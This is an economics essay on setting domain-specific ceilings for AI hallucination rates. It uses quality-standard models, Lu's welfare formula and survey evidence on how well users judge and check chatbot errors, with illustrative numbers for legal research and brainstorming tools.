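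*Appliance Efficiency Standards and Price Discrimination* (Spurlock, 2013) found that washer prices fell abruptly when new standards took effect, mostly among machines in the lower-middle range of efficiency. One would expect this if manufacturers had been keeping their cheaper models unattractive so that richer customers would pay for better ones. *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?* (Brucal and Roberts, 2019) concluded that standards also appear to have sped up innovation.

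Washers are a favourable case, however, because a laboratory can measure how much electricity one uses, and a machine that passes there will behave much the same at home. The threshold for the voluntary Energy Star label also rose at the same time as the 2007 standard, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the ban caused.

### Which of these markets looks like AI?

A language model's developer pays for training once, but computing power, searches and checks add to the cost of every answer. In *A Note on the Costs of Quality in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, Michaelis and Ziesemer (2025) analyse firms with both fixed and per-unit costs. They find that the lower-quality firm's profit rises if the unit cost of every level of quality goes up, so that firm might lobby for rules that make every firm's answers more expensive to produce.

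The mix of fixed and per-answer costs also varies between companies. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can spread the cost of training over a huge number of users. A small company that sells legal research built on one of their models pays for each answer, and often pays more for a better model. A ceiling for legal research would apply to the small company's product, so Crampes and Hollander's version probably fits this case better than Ronnen's, and the ceiling would probably raise some prices.

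Developers can change their published prices overnight, which looks like price competition. But when they are short of computing power, they ration use instead, because a price cut would bring in customers they can't serve. Valletti's less favourable result then becomes more relevant. That result would matter less in a specialised field such as law, whose users together need only a small part of the available computing power.

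Ronnen's model is harder to apply to free versions. Its lower-quality firm covers the cost of improving its product by raising the price a little, which a vendor can't do if the product has to stay free. The vendor could instead limit the number of questions, show advertisements or withdraw the free version for legal and medical questions. The same company often sells the paid version, so it may be keeping the free one worse to encourage people to upgrade, much as Spurlock suspects of the washer manufacturers. If so, a ceiling could improve the free version at little cost. But if the free version is worse because good answers are expensive to produce, the ceiling would take away something useful.

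As with the doctors, much depends on how useful the poor product was. In Ronnen's standard case, a product of quality zero is worth nothing to anyone. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, adds a baseline benefit that buyers get from any product, however poor, and notes that the cheap producer may earn the most in "value" markets. A free chatbot that drafts letters well but gets some facts wrong has such a benefit, while a medical chatbot that is often wrong about doses may have none.

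General-purpose AI also differs from Ronnen's model, which has two firms, one of which deliberately stays at a fifth of the other's quality. AI has more than two serious competitors, and the leading developers all seem to be trying to have the best model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already hold prices down. A ceiling that drove them out of a domain would remove the kind of competition that the floor creates in Ronnen's model. If the ceiling failed to drive them out, because nobody can inspect what people run on their own computers, some users would switch to them from the regulated services, as some children moved from regulated centres to home-based care.

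A ceiling is more promising for specialised tools. In a field with two or three vendors, where accuracy comes mainly from a database or training that each of them pays for once, the weaker vendor may be keeping its quality low to avoid a price war. Even there, the regulator must also consider newcomers, who have to pay the whole cost of meeting the ceiling before they have any customers. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, show that when entry involves such costs, it can be better to limit how much the established firm may sell, because an entrant protected from a price war can afford to invest in quality. Such a limit would be an odd policy for medical advice, since it would steer patients away from the best tool available.

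Established vendors can also influence where the regulator sets the ceiling. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) found that if the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and total welfare falls. A leading developer could do something similar by designing its next legal or medical product around its own accuracy target while the ceiling is still under discussion.

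## How strict should each domain's ceiling be if buyers underrate errors?

In Ronnen's model, firms take each other into account when choosing quality. Lu leaves out this rivalry, studies buyers who give hallucinations too little weight, and derives a formula for the best hallucination rate in each domain. Surprisingly, the formula doesn't depend on how much buyers underrate errors.

### What buyers expect and what they get

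Lu's buyer, a business choosing a model to build a specialised product on, gets this benefit from a model with price P and hallucination rate H:

U = δ − αP − θH + ε

Here δ stands for the model's other qualities and ε for the buyer's personal taste. α measures how much the buyer minds paying one more dollar, and θ measures how much the buyer minds one more percentage point of hallucinations. Dividing θ by α gives w, the buyer's willingness to pay, in dollars, to avoid one more percentage point of hallucinations.

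This is what the business experiences once the product is in use. When it chooses a model, it replaces θ with ρθ, where ρ is awareness. Economists call the first version experienced utility and the second decision utility.

For example, suppose two models differ only in that one costs $15 more and hallucinates three percentage points less often. If w is $8 and ρ is 0.3, the improvement is worth $24 to a business but looks worth only $7.20, so the better model seems $7.80 too expensive. Tastes vary, so some businesses will buy it anyway. Lu uses the logit formula, a standard way to predict how buyers divide between products. With α at 0.05, it predicts that about 40% of businesses choose the better model. If businesses were fully aware, 61% would.

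A model's price is the cost of reaching its hallucination rate, c(H), plus a fixed markup. Lu measures welfare as the benefit buyers thought they would get, minus the harm to themselves that they overlooked, minus the harm to other people.

### The best rate

Welfare is highest, Lu finds, when every model sold for a domain has the hallucination rate at which

−c′(H) = w + ζ

The left side is the cost of cutting the rate by one more percentage point. A cut is worth making as long as it costs less than the buyer's gain, w, plus everyone else's gain, ζ. Both gains differ between domains, so the best rate does too.

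Buyers' awareness of hallucinations no longer affects how strict the ceiling should be. Buyers who misjudge hallucinations do harm by choosing the wrong model, and there is no wrong choice if every model has the same rate. Contrary to Lu's explanation, customers would still switch vendors if one vendor changed its rate, but total harm would not change because they would move to another vendor with the same rate. This argument assumes that every customer buys from some vendor, which becomes a problem once people can choose not to buy at all.

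Lu takes much of this set-up from Houde and Myers's (2019) study of refrigerators, *Heterogeneous (Mis-) Perceptions of Energy Costs*. In their analysis, the best efficiency standard is the point where saving one more unit of electricity costs as much as that unit plus the damage from generating it. This standard doesn't depend on what buyers believe about running costs.

### Two domains, two ceilings

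Suppose that a hallucination rate of H% costs a vendor 90/H dollars a month per customer, so that 10% costs $9 and 3% costs $30. Cutting the rate by one more point then costs about 90/H². Buyers take 30% of the harm to themselves into account, and vendors supply the rate that these buyers think they want, where 90/H² = ρw. (This last assumption is an addition, because Lu doesn't explain how vendors choose their rates.)

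In legal research, let w be $8 and ζ be $2. Buyers act as if a percentage point of hallucination were worth $2.40, so the market settles at 6.1%. The best rate is 3%, where one more point costs $10. In brainstorming, where errors matter much less, let w be $0.80 and ζ be $0.10, which gives a market rate of 19.4% and a best rate of 10%.

The table adds up the vendor's cost and all the harm, in dollars a month for one customer in each domain.

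| Rule | Legal research | Brainstorming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 75.9 | 22.1 | 98.0 |
| One ceiling of 4.1% for both | 62.8 | 25.8 | 88.6 |
| Ceilings of 3% and 10% | 60.0 | 18.0 | 78.0 |

The best single ceiling is 4.1%, but it makes brainstorming worse than having no rule because it raises the vendor's cost from under $5 to about $22 to prevent errors that do little harm. Separate ceilings save another $10.60, which is more than the single ceiling saves over having no rule. However, they require the regulator to tell a legal question from a brainstorming session, which isn't always easy.

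A ceiling can also be too strict for its own domain. With a 1% ceiling, the legal tool would cost $90 a month and the total would be $100, compared with $75.90 with no ceiling. Any legal ceiling below about 1.5% would lead to a higher total than having no ceiling.

The cost function has to include more than the developer's spending. Lu mentions that developers trade hallucinations off against other aspects of performance, but Lu's model holds those aspects fixed. If a vendor meets the 3% ceiling by refusing difficult questions, the cost of compliance includes the value of the answers users lose. The best ceiling is then looser than one based on the developer's spending alone.

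### What awareness still decides

Awareness doesn't affect where the legal ceiling belongs, but it makes a great difference to how much the ceiling achieves.

| Awareness (ρ) | Market rate | Best ceiling | Monthly saving from the best ceiling | A ceiling does harm if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.6% | 3% | $54.60 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 6.1% | 3% | $15.90 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 3% | $6.40 | 1.9% |
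| 1 | 3.4% | 3% | $0.40 | 2.7% |

If lawyers were fully aware, the market would already be close to the best rate, and a ceiling would save only 40 cents. Most of the saving in this example comes from protecting buyers against their own mistakes, not from protecting courts and opponents. For a regulator who isn't sure of the right number, the last column shows that a ceiling that is somewhat too strict still does good when buyers ignore most of the harm, but leaves everyone worse off when they take nearly all of it into account.

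Awareness also matters for measuring w. A regulator who infers w from what lawyers pay for more accurate tools will get $2.40 a point instead of the true $8, and the formula will then give a ceiling of 4.5% instead of 3%. To correct this, the regulator has to know ρ after all, or estimate the harm directly.

Lu's argument also depends on how long buyers stay unaware. The business in it chooses only once, but would presumably choose better when renewing its contract. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models repeated dealings, in which a user who experiences a hallucination leaves the market and a new, uninformed user arrives. Vendors then lose customers when they make errors, which gives them some reason to be careful even if newcomers know nothing. Lu's argument fits best where buyers sign long contracts or where new buyers keep replacing experienced ones.

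### Where the gains come from

Lu divides the effect of a ceiling into three parts, following the method that Houde and Myers used for appliances. The table shows these parts for each of the two best ceilings.

| Change in dollars a month | Legal research (6.1% to 3%) | Brainstorming (19.4% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit as buyers perceive it | −7.81 | −2.10 |
| Harm to themselves that buyers had overlooked | +17.49 | +5.24 |
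| Harm to other people | +6.25 | +0.94 |
| Total | +15.93 | +4.08 |

The ceiling raises the price of the legal tool by $15.30, but lawyers think the improvement is worth only $7.50, so it looks like a bad deal to them. Lu says that some ceiling can make this perceived benefit positive. Houde and Myers consider that unlikely for buyers who underrate running costs, and no ceiling can do it in this example because vendors already supply what buyers think they want. Customers would probably say no if a regulator asked whether they wanted the ceiling.

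This argument is paternalistic, and it depends on experienced utility being the right measure. If lawyers choose the cheap tool because they check every citation anyway, their true willingness to pay for accuracy is low and they aren't making a mistake. Houde and Myers faced the same problem with refrigerators, because a buyer who seems to neglect electricity bills may just be short of cash. Their best evidence of real mistakes, which doesn't require guessing what buyers valued, comes from sales that sometimes made an efficient refrigerator cheaper than an otherwise identical one that used more electricity. A third to a half of buyers still chose the less efficient one.

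### A ceiling or a charge?

Economists usually prefer to charge for harm instead of limiting it. A regulator could charge AI vendors for each percentage point of hallucinations and let them choose their own rates. In the legal example, the right charge is u, the harm per point that the buyer ignores, which is 0.7 × $8 of harm to the buyer plus $2 to others, or $7.60. Vendors would then cut their rates until removing another point cost $10, the sum of the $2.40 of harm that buyers do count and the $7.60 charge. This happens at 3%, the same rate as under the ceiling.

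Houde and Myers argue that a standard works better than a tax when some buyers misjudge costs more than others. They analysed refrigerator sales at a large American retailer from 2008 to 2012. About half of buyers weighed electricity costs roughly correctly, many gave them too little weight, and a smaller group too much. A tax on electricity mostly changes the choices of buyers who already consider electricity costs, whereas a standard removes the wasteful refrigerators that inattentive buyers would have bought.

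Their best tax also varied greatly depending on which buyers made which mistakes, while their best standard hardly changed. With carbon damage of $50 a ton, the best tax was $75.70 a ton if every buyer made the average mistake. With the full range of mistakes, it was minus $25.70 a ton, a subsidy for pollution, because the people who overestimate running costs react most strongly to a tax.

This argument is weaker for AI, because a tax on electricity is hidden in the bills that buyers overlook. A charge on AI vendors would show up in the price of the tool, which Lu's buyers do notice. Suppose half of lawyers ignore hallucinations completely and the other half have an awareness of 0.6. A charge of $7.60 would lead to hallucination rates of 3.4% for the first half and 2.7% for the second. The average cost would be less than 50 cents a month higher than under the ceiling.

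The regulator's knowledge matters more. It needs to know how aware buyers are of errors to set the charge, and what vendors' costs are to set the ceiling. If it wrongly assumes that lawyers are fully aware, it charges only $2 and the rate ends up at 4.5%. If reaching a rate of H% costs 160/H dollars instead of 90/H, the best legal rate is 4%, and a 3% ceiling is too strict. The $7.60 charge would have led vendors to 4% even if the regulator knew nothing about their costs.

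Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, restates a well-known rule from a 1974 article for choosing between a charge and a limit when costs are uncertain. A charge is better if the benefit of further cuts changes more slowly than their cost, and a limit is better if it changes faster. Lu assumes that each percentage point does the same harm as the last, so the benefit of further cuts stays constant while their cost rises. By Weitzman's rule, those assumptions favour a charge. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argued that a charge is better even when the harm per unit varies, provided the charge can vary with it.

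Lu doubts that market-based instruments are practical. This would be a strong objection to charging vendors for each harmful false statement, because misinformation is hard to track. But a regulator that can test whether a tool meets a 3% ceiling could also base a charge on the test result.

The other answer is to let the ceiling vary. Lu adapts this idea from Kellogg's *Gasoline Price Uncertainty and the Design of Fuel Economy Standards* (2017). In October 2012, the United States fixed its fuel economy standards for cars through 2021. The pre-tax price of gasoline then fell from $3.45 a gallon to $1.51 by January 2016, so drivers wanted less efficient cars and the standards became more expensive to meet. In Kellogg's model, a standard that loosened automatically when gasoline got cheaper would work as well as a charge.

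Lu's ceiling depends on w and ζ, but unlike the price of gasoline, neither can be looked up. A ceiling that varies only with w and ζ also doesn't address uncertain costs.

Kellogg finds that a standard that has to stay fixed should be laxer than the usual rule suggests. Suppose the regulator must set the legal ceiling before it knows whether reaching a rate of H% will cost 20/H or 160/H dollars, and the two are equally likely. The usual rule uses the average, 90/H, which gives a ceiling of 3%. But if costs are low, vendors will reach 2.9% on their own, so the ceiling makes a difference only if costs are high. The best rate is then 4%, so the regulator should choose 4%. Kellogg shows that a fixed standard set by the usual rule can be worse than no standard.

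### Can a ceiling raise the average hallucination rate?

Lu states that a ceiling does not raise the average hallucination rate, weighted by how many buyers choose each model. Two of the three parts of the welfare calculation depend on this claim, which is usually but not always true.

Suppose one legal tool hallucinates in 20% of answers and has 10% of customers, while its rival hallucinates in 10% and has the other 90%. The average rate across customers is 11%. A ceiling of 15% makes the worse tool improve to 15%, which attracts enough customers to raise its share to 25%. The new average is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 10%, or 11.25%. The tool's original customers are better off, but others have switched to it from a rival that is still more accurate.

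This can happen in Lu's model. With the cost function from the example, improving the tool from 20% to 15% raises its price by $1.50, and lawyers with an awareness of 0.3 value the improvement at $12. If α is about 0.105, the logit formula gives exactly this change in market share. Perceived private benefit rises by $1.74 per customer in the market, but the harm that buyers overlook rises by $1.40 and the harm to others by $0.50, so the ceiling leaves people $0.16 worse off on average.

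The average can rise only if complying makes a bad tool more attractive to buyers who underrate errors. When vendors already supply what buyers think they want, compliance makes the tool less attractive and Lu's statement holds. Compliance can make the tool more attractive if the vendor was withholding an improvement its customers would gladly have paid for, as Ronnen's lower-quality firm does. A ceiling of 10% would solve the problem here because both tools would then be equally accurate, so a lax ceiling is not always the cautious choice.

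Users may also change how they use the tool. Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2012), in *Externalities, Internalities, and the Targeting of Energy Policy*, point out that car buyers decide both which car to buy and how far to drive it. Correcting both decisions takes two policies: a fuel tax for the pollution, and a subsidy for efficient cars to help buyers who underrate fuel costs. In Lu's model, buyers only choose which tool to buy, so one ceiling can deal with both problems. In practice, lawyers also decide how carefully to check the answers. If they check less because the tool has become more accurate, each remaining error does more damage, and the ceiling achieves less than the formula predicts.

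### When people can go without

Every buyer in Lu's model buys something. Houde and Myers likewise study people who have already decided to buy a refrigerator, and they assume that manufacturers redesign every banned model instead of withdrawing it. Assuming that everyone buys is reasonable for refrigerators, since few people choose to live without one. But many people choose not to pay for a legal research tool, and more will make that choice if a ceiling doubles its price.

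A quality standard can lose some of its benefit by raising prices. When fuel economy standards make new cars more expensive, for example, people keep their old ones longer. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimate that this eliminates 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings.

The following extension, which isn't in Lu's paper, adds the option of going without the tool. Let s₀ be the share of potential users who do so, and let D₀ be the uncounted harm that results, meaning only the harm they overlook when they decide against the tool and the harm that falls on others. For a tenant who misses a filing deadline and loses a home, D₀ could include the part of the loss that the tenant didn't foresee and the cost of emergency shelter. For someone who asks a good lawyer instead, it may be close to zero.

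Now tighten the ceiling slightly. For each percentage point, the price rises by −c′, but users think they gain only ρw, so the tool looks worse by −c′ − ρw. According to the logit formula, a fraction s₀α(−c′ − ρw) of its users will leave. Each of them stops causing uncounted harm of uH by using the tool, and starts causing D₀ by going without. Adding this to the benefits of a stricter ceiling gives

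−c′ = w + ζ + s₀α(−c′ − ρw)(uH − D₀)

The ceiling should be stricter than Lu's formula implies if the tool does more uncounted harm than going without it (uH > D₀), because some of the people the ceiling drives away are better off without the tool. It should be looser if going without does more uncounted harm. In the legal example, u is $7.60 and the best rate was 3%, so the two harms are equal when D₀ is $22.80 a month.

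If 30% of potential users go without at the best ceiling and α is 0.05, the best legal ceiling is 2.6% when going without does no uncounted harm, 3.5% when D₀ is $60, and 4.2% when D₀ is $150. Unlike in Lu's formula, awareness matters here, because it affects both how many people leave and how much harm they had been overlooking. If vendors' profits count too, D₀ must also include the markup, because a customer who leaves stops paying it.

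However large D₀ is, the best ceiling in this example stays below the market rate of 6.1%. At that rate, a very small cut in the error rate costs exactly what users think it is worth, so it drives away almost nobody and still prevents some harm. This supports a mild ceiling even where people badly need the tool, as long as vendors can comply at the assumed cost and stay in the market.

A ceiling should be based on the D₀ of the people who would leave because of it, which may differ from the average. Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about subsidies for energy-efficient products, whose value depends on the mistakes of the buyers who respond to them, not those of the average buyer. In an experiment at a home improvement store, they gave shoppers randomly chosen discounts on efficient light bulbs. The best discount depended heavily on whether the shoppers it won over had been undervaluing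 the bulbs. For legal tools, the people most likely to leave are those for whom an extra $15 a month is a lot of money. If they also can't afford a lawyer, the average D₀ for legal research will be lower than theirs, and a ceiling based on it will be too strict.

In medicine, going without a chatbot may be less harmful than it sounds. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which people who used older chatbots to assess medical scenarios did no better than people who used their usual resources.

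### Is willingness to pay a fair basis for protection?

Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. In Lu's notation it is θ/α, and α is larger for poorer people because each dollar matters more to them. Suppose a tenant and a company lawyer dislike hallucinations equally, but each dollar matters three times as much to the tenant. If the lawyer's w is $8, the tenant's is $2.67. With the same external harm, the best ceiling is 3% for a tool that serves companies and 4.4% for one that serves tenants, so tenants get weaker protection even though they may have more to lose.

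A serious defence of this result is that the tenant has to pay for the protection. The table shows the tenant's monthly cost, with errors valued at $2.67 a point and external harm left out.

| Ceiling on the tenant's tool | Cost of the tool | Harm to the tenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (market rate 10.6%) | $8.50 | $28.30 | $36.80 |
| 4.4% | $20.50 | $11.70 | $32.20 |
| 3% | $30.00 | $8.00 | $38.00 |

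If the tenant has to pay for equal protection, the 3% ceiling leaves them worse off than no ceiling, because they would rather spend the last $9.50 on food or rent.

The defence works only if $2.67 is what the tenant would pay with full awareness. A regulator who infers w from what poor people buy may confuse low income with low awareness. Houde and Myers found that almost 30% of the poorest group of refrigerator buyers severely misjudged energy costs, compared with 12% to 19% in the other income groups. If legal tools are similar, market data would understate poor users' willingness to pay even more than other users'.

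Adding up dollars also treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, so a small loss to a rich client can outweigh an eviction. A government that rejects this could use the same w for all users of legal tools, much as many agencies value a life saved equally regardless of income. It would then have to decide who pays for the extra accuracy. In this example, a subsidy of about $9.50 a month would let the tenant buy the 3% tool for the price of the 4.4% one.

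## What is known about users' awareness and the cost of errors?

The legal example used an awareness of 0.3, a willingness to pay of $8 a point and an external harm of $2. All three numbers are invented, and Lu doesn't estimate them either. Lu assumes that someone can measure willingness to pay and put bounds on external harm, and says that complete ignorance and perfect awareness are both unlikely. A regulator would need actual figures and would have to know what happens to people who go without the tool.

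### Beliefs about errors and awareness

Most of the research measures how accurate people think chatbots are. Awareness, ρ, is slightly different. It is the share of the true gap between tools' error rates that a buyer perceives, since buyers choose by comparing tools. The careful legal tool hallucinates in 5% of answers and the careless one in 15%. A buyer who thinks every tool errs half as often as it does sees rates of 2.5% and 7.5%, a gap of five points instead of ten, so ρ is 0.5. A buyer who underestimates every tool's error rate by four points sees 1% and 11%. This buyer is also too optimistic but perceives the whole gap, so ρ is 1. A third buyer, who believes all chatbots make things up 30% of the time, is far too pessimistic but perceives no gap, so ρ is 0.

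Evidence that people overestimate chatbots' accuracy therefore doesn't prove that they would pay too little for a better one. Most experiments also study people using a finished chatbot, whereas Lu's buyer is a business choosing a model to build on. The experiments are still relevant because a business will struggle to charge for accuracy that its customers can't recognise.

### Do people expect too few errors?

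Americans generally know that chatbots make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month, also in May 2025, and 81% recalled getting an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

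People generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, according to research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think models know the "calibration gap". There is also a "discrimination gap", the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

People can be very bad at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a model's answer without sources or an explanation got 67% of questions right when the model was right and 22% when it was wrong. They agreed with the model more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%), and spent less time on the wrong answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What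 Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found almost the same drop in accuracy, from 67% to 25%.

However, the first experiment deliberately used questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study could answer, and the researchers warn that this choice probably explains the greater appeal of wrong answers. Experiments like these also make the model wrong far more often than people may be used to. Someone whose usual tool is right 95% of the time can reasonably trust it, but will look gullible in an experiment where half the answers are wrong. The results are therefore better evidence of the effects of undetected errors than of ρ.

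### How often do people check?

A hallucination does less harm if the user catches it. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 people out of 1,000 said they never check and 14 said they always do. Yet in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants named factual content as something they always verify. The samples and the wording both differ, and self-reports of a virtuous habit probably depend a lot on how the question is asked.

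A user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often people inspected the sources that chatbots gave them. ChatGPT users inspected sources most often, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to track 199 people as they answered six factual questions. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Participants did not check wrong answers detectably more or less often than right ones. People who trusted chatbots checked less, so checking seems to be more a personal habit than a response to a dubious answer. Participants may have checked more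 than they would at home, since they earned a small bonus for each correct answer and had a search button next to the chatbot.

Checking doesn't always help, either. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers, although consulting other AI tools did. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results tend to mislead, so websites may well help more with everyday questions.

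This split between users who habitually check and those who don't makes it hard for a regulator to set a single ceiling. A hallucination mainly wastes time for a user who checks everything, but a user who checks nothing may lose a court case because of it. A ceiling based on the average of the two will be stricter than the first user needs and too lax for the second.

### Warnings and confidence labels

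In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people true, slightly false and very false answers written by GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. A general warning that answers might be inaccurate made people rate the false ones as a little less accurate, without significantly changing their view of the true ones.

In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions carried a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. These additions slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect vanished once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. One reason labels have so little effect may be that users interpret them differently. In earlier interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage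 to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean the proportion of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source.

Steyvers's team had more success by changing the answers themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap for all three models tested.

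Kelley and colleagues found that people dislike being told that AI makes mistakes but like advice to double-check. Either message might make users more careful, but neither would change ρ much. The same message would appear under both the more and less reliable tools, so buyers still couldn't tell which was worth the extra $60.

### Are experts and regular users better judges?

Expertise does not fully protect users from LLM errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered unaltered advice and scored 84.9% on average. The others were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, a difference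 of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the altered cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group avoided the errors by not consulting it.

Regular use has mixed effects. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, frequent users knew more about how chatbots work, which helped people reject wrong answers, but they also trusted chatbots more, which made people less likely to reject them. People who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong about it. Among Kelley and colleagues' respondents, those very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with those who weren't familiar with it. Yet some people said they had stopped checking answers because experience had made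 them more trusting.

That trust may be justified if the tool has been reliable, but users learn little from experience when nobody points out the errors. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a report from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study led by Aalto University in which ChatGPT users of all abilities overestimated how well they had done. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use can't fully correct people's misperceptions because an AI system's true capability is hard to learn. This casts doubt on Lu's assumption that buyers discover the full harm once they start using the product, and suggests that many chatbot answers are closer to credence goods, at least where errors have no obvious consequences.

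### Can people trust chatbots too little?

Lu's model doesn't allow buyers to exaggerate the harm from hallucinations, because ρ can't exceed 1, but some people do seem to be too suspicious. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected its answer when it was right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it at work, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), which is about lie detection rather than chatbot answers, people who thought that they or the average person could outperform the model departed further from its scores.

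Suppose lawyers in the earlier example have a ρ of 1.5. They act as if each percentage point costs them $12 instead of $8, so vendors supply a hallucination rate of 2.7%. That is already below the best rate of 3%, so the best ceiling would change nothing. The same is true whenever ρ is above 1.25, because lawyers then overestimate their own cost per point by more than the $2 of harm to others that they ignore.

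Distrustful people won't necessarily pay more for accuracy. Someone who believes that every chatbot makes things up 30% of the time has no reason to pay for a better one and may use none at all. The harm from this distrust depends on what the person does instead of using a chatbot. A ceiling on hallucination rates could reduce the distrust if people believed the regulator enforced the limit.

### What is accuracy worth to users?

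Warren and colleagues asked people how important it would be to know when a chatbot isn't confident in its answer. The share who considered it important was 79% for health, 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning, 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and games. This order fits the idea that medicine and law need stricter limits than casual uses. But the question was about being told of uncertainty, not about getting fewer errors, and respondents didn't have to give anything up in return. The figures don't mean that accuracy in health is worth only about twice as much as accuracy in games.

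Subscription prices are little help in estimating the value of fewer hallucinations, because a more expensive model may hallucinate less but also write better, handle longer documents and allow more questions.

A choice experiment could isolate the value lawyers place on accuracy by offering them two tools that differ only in price and hallucination rate. Suppose half of the lawyers choose the better tool when it costs $15 more and hallucinates three percentage points less often. A typical lawyer then values each point at $5. This is ρw, the value lawyers perceive, which may be lower than w. The researchers could offer a second group a similar choice after explaining in detail what such errors cost lawyers. If half of that group would pay $24 for the same improvement, w is $8 and ρ is about 0.63. The surveys by Warren's and Kelley's teams didn't ask anyone to trade money for accuracy, so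 they can't be used to estimate w or ρ.

People's checking habits give a rough idea of how much they think an error would cost. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes, worth $1, and always reveals any error. A person who expects one answer in ten to be wrong and still doesn't check is acting as if an error costs less than $10. If they expect one in fifty to be wrong, the limit is $50. Someone may therefore skip the check because they think errors are rare or because they think errors don't matter. The people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues gave both reasons, and some added that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time.

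Fortunately, a rough figure for w might be enough. With the cost function from the legal example and $2 of external harm, the best ceiling is 3.9% if w is $4 and 2.2% if w is $16. A fourfold difference in willingness to pay changes the ceiling by less than a factor of two. (A different cost function could make it more sensitive.)

Researchers would also have to make sure that people were valuing a reduction in hallucinations specifically. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public. Participants worried about false statements, but also about missing details and wrong priorities. One professional pointed out that following sensible-sounding advice to set boundaries can provoke a violent partner. Such advice may contain no hallucination, so a survey that asked what people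 would pay for "safer" medical answers would overstate the value of a ceiling that only limits hallucinations.

### How much do errors cost other people?

The count of more than 2,000 court decisions involving fabricated material combines harm to users with harm to others. A sanction, such as the $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, harms the person who relied on the tool, while the judge and the opponent lose time. If the court orders the user to pay the opponent's costs, those costs become harm to the user and belong in w instead of ζ.

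If each of these cases wasted $3,000 of other people's time, the total would be about $6 million worldwide, which is tiny for a technology with so many users. This is a minimum because it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and any case that a court decided wrongly as a result.

A regulator would need to know the harm per percentage point, ζ, which depends on how many hallucinations users miss. Suppose a lawyer asks a tool 100 questions a month, so raising the hallucination rate by one percentage point adds one hallucinated answer a month. If one in 1,000 of those answers ends up in a court filing and costs others $3,000, ζ is $3 and the best legal ceiling is 2.9%. If one in 100 does, ζ is $30 and the best ceiling is 1.5%. A regulator can't tell from court records which of these rates is closer to the true one.

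Evidence from publishing also consists mostly of incidents. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. It also mentions Benj Edwards, a reporter covering AI who lost a job after publishing quotes that an AI tool had made up. The error harmed him, the people misquoted, and readers who believed the quotes. An invented reference in a research paper can also harm others, since readers waste time looking for it and other researchers may copy it. Participants in *Verification Without Distrust* often gave made-up references as a reason for checking, but those were references they had caught.

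Error rates are available for some kinds of public information. NPR (November 2026) reported a test in which 14% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California, San Diego, study in which AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about products. People were nonetheless more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human-written one. But an error rate does not measure external harm. A shopper who buys a bad product bears most of the loss, and a voter who notices that a date is wrong may lose only a minute.

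### Compared with what?

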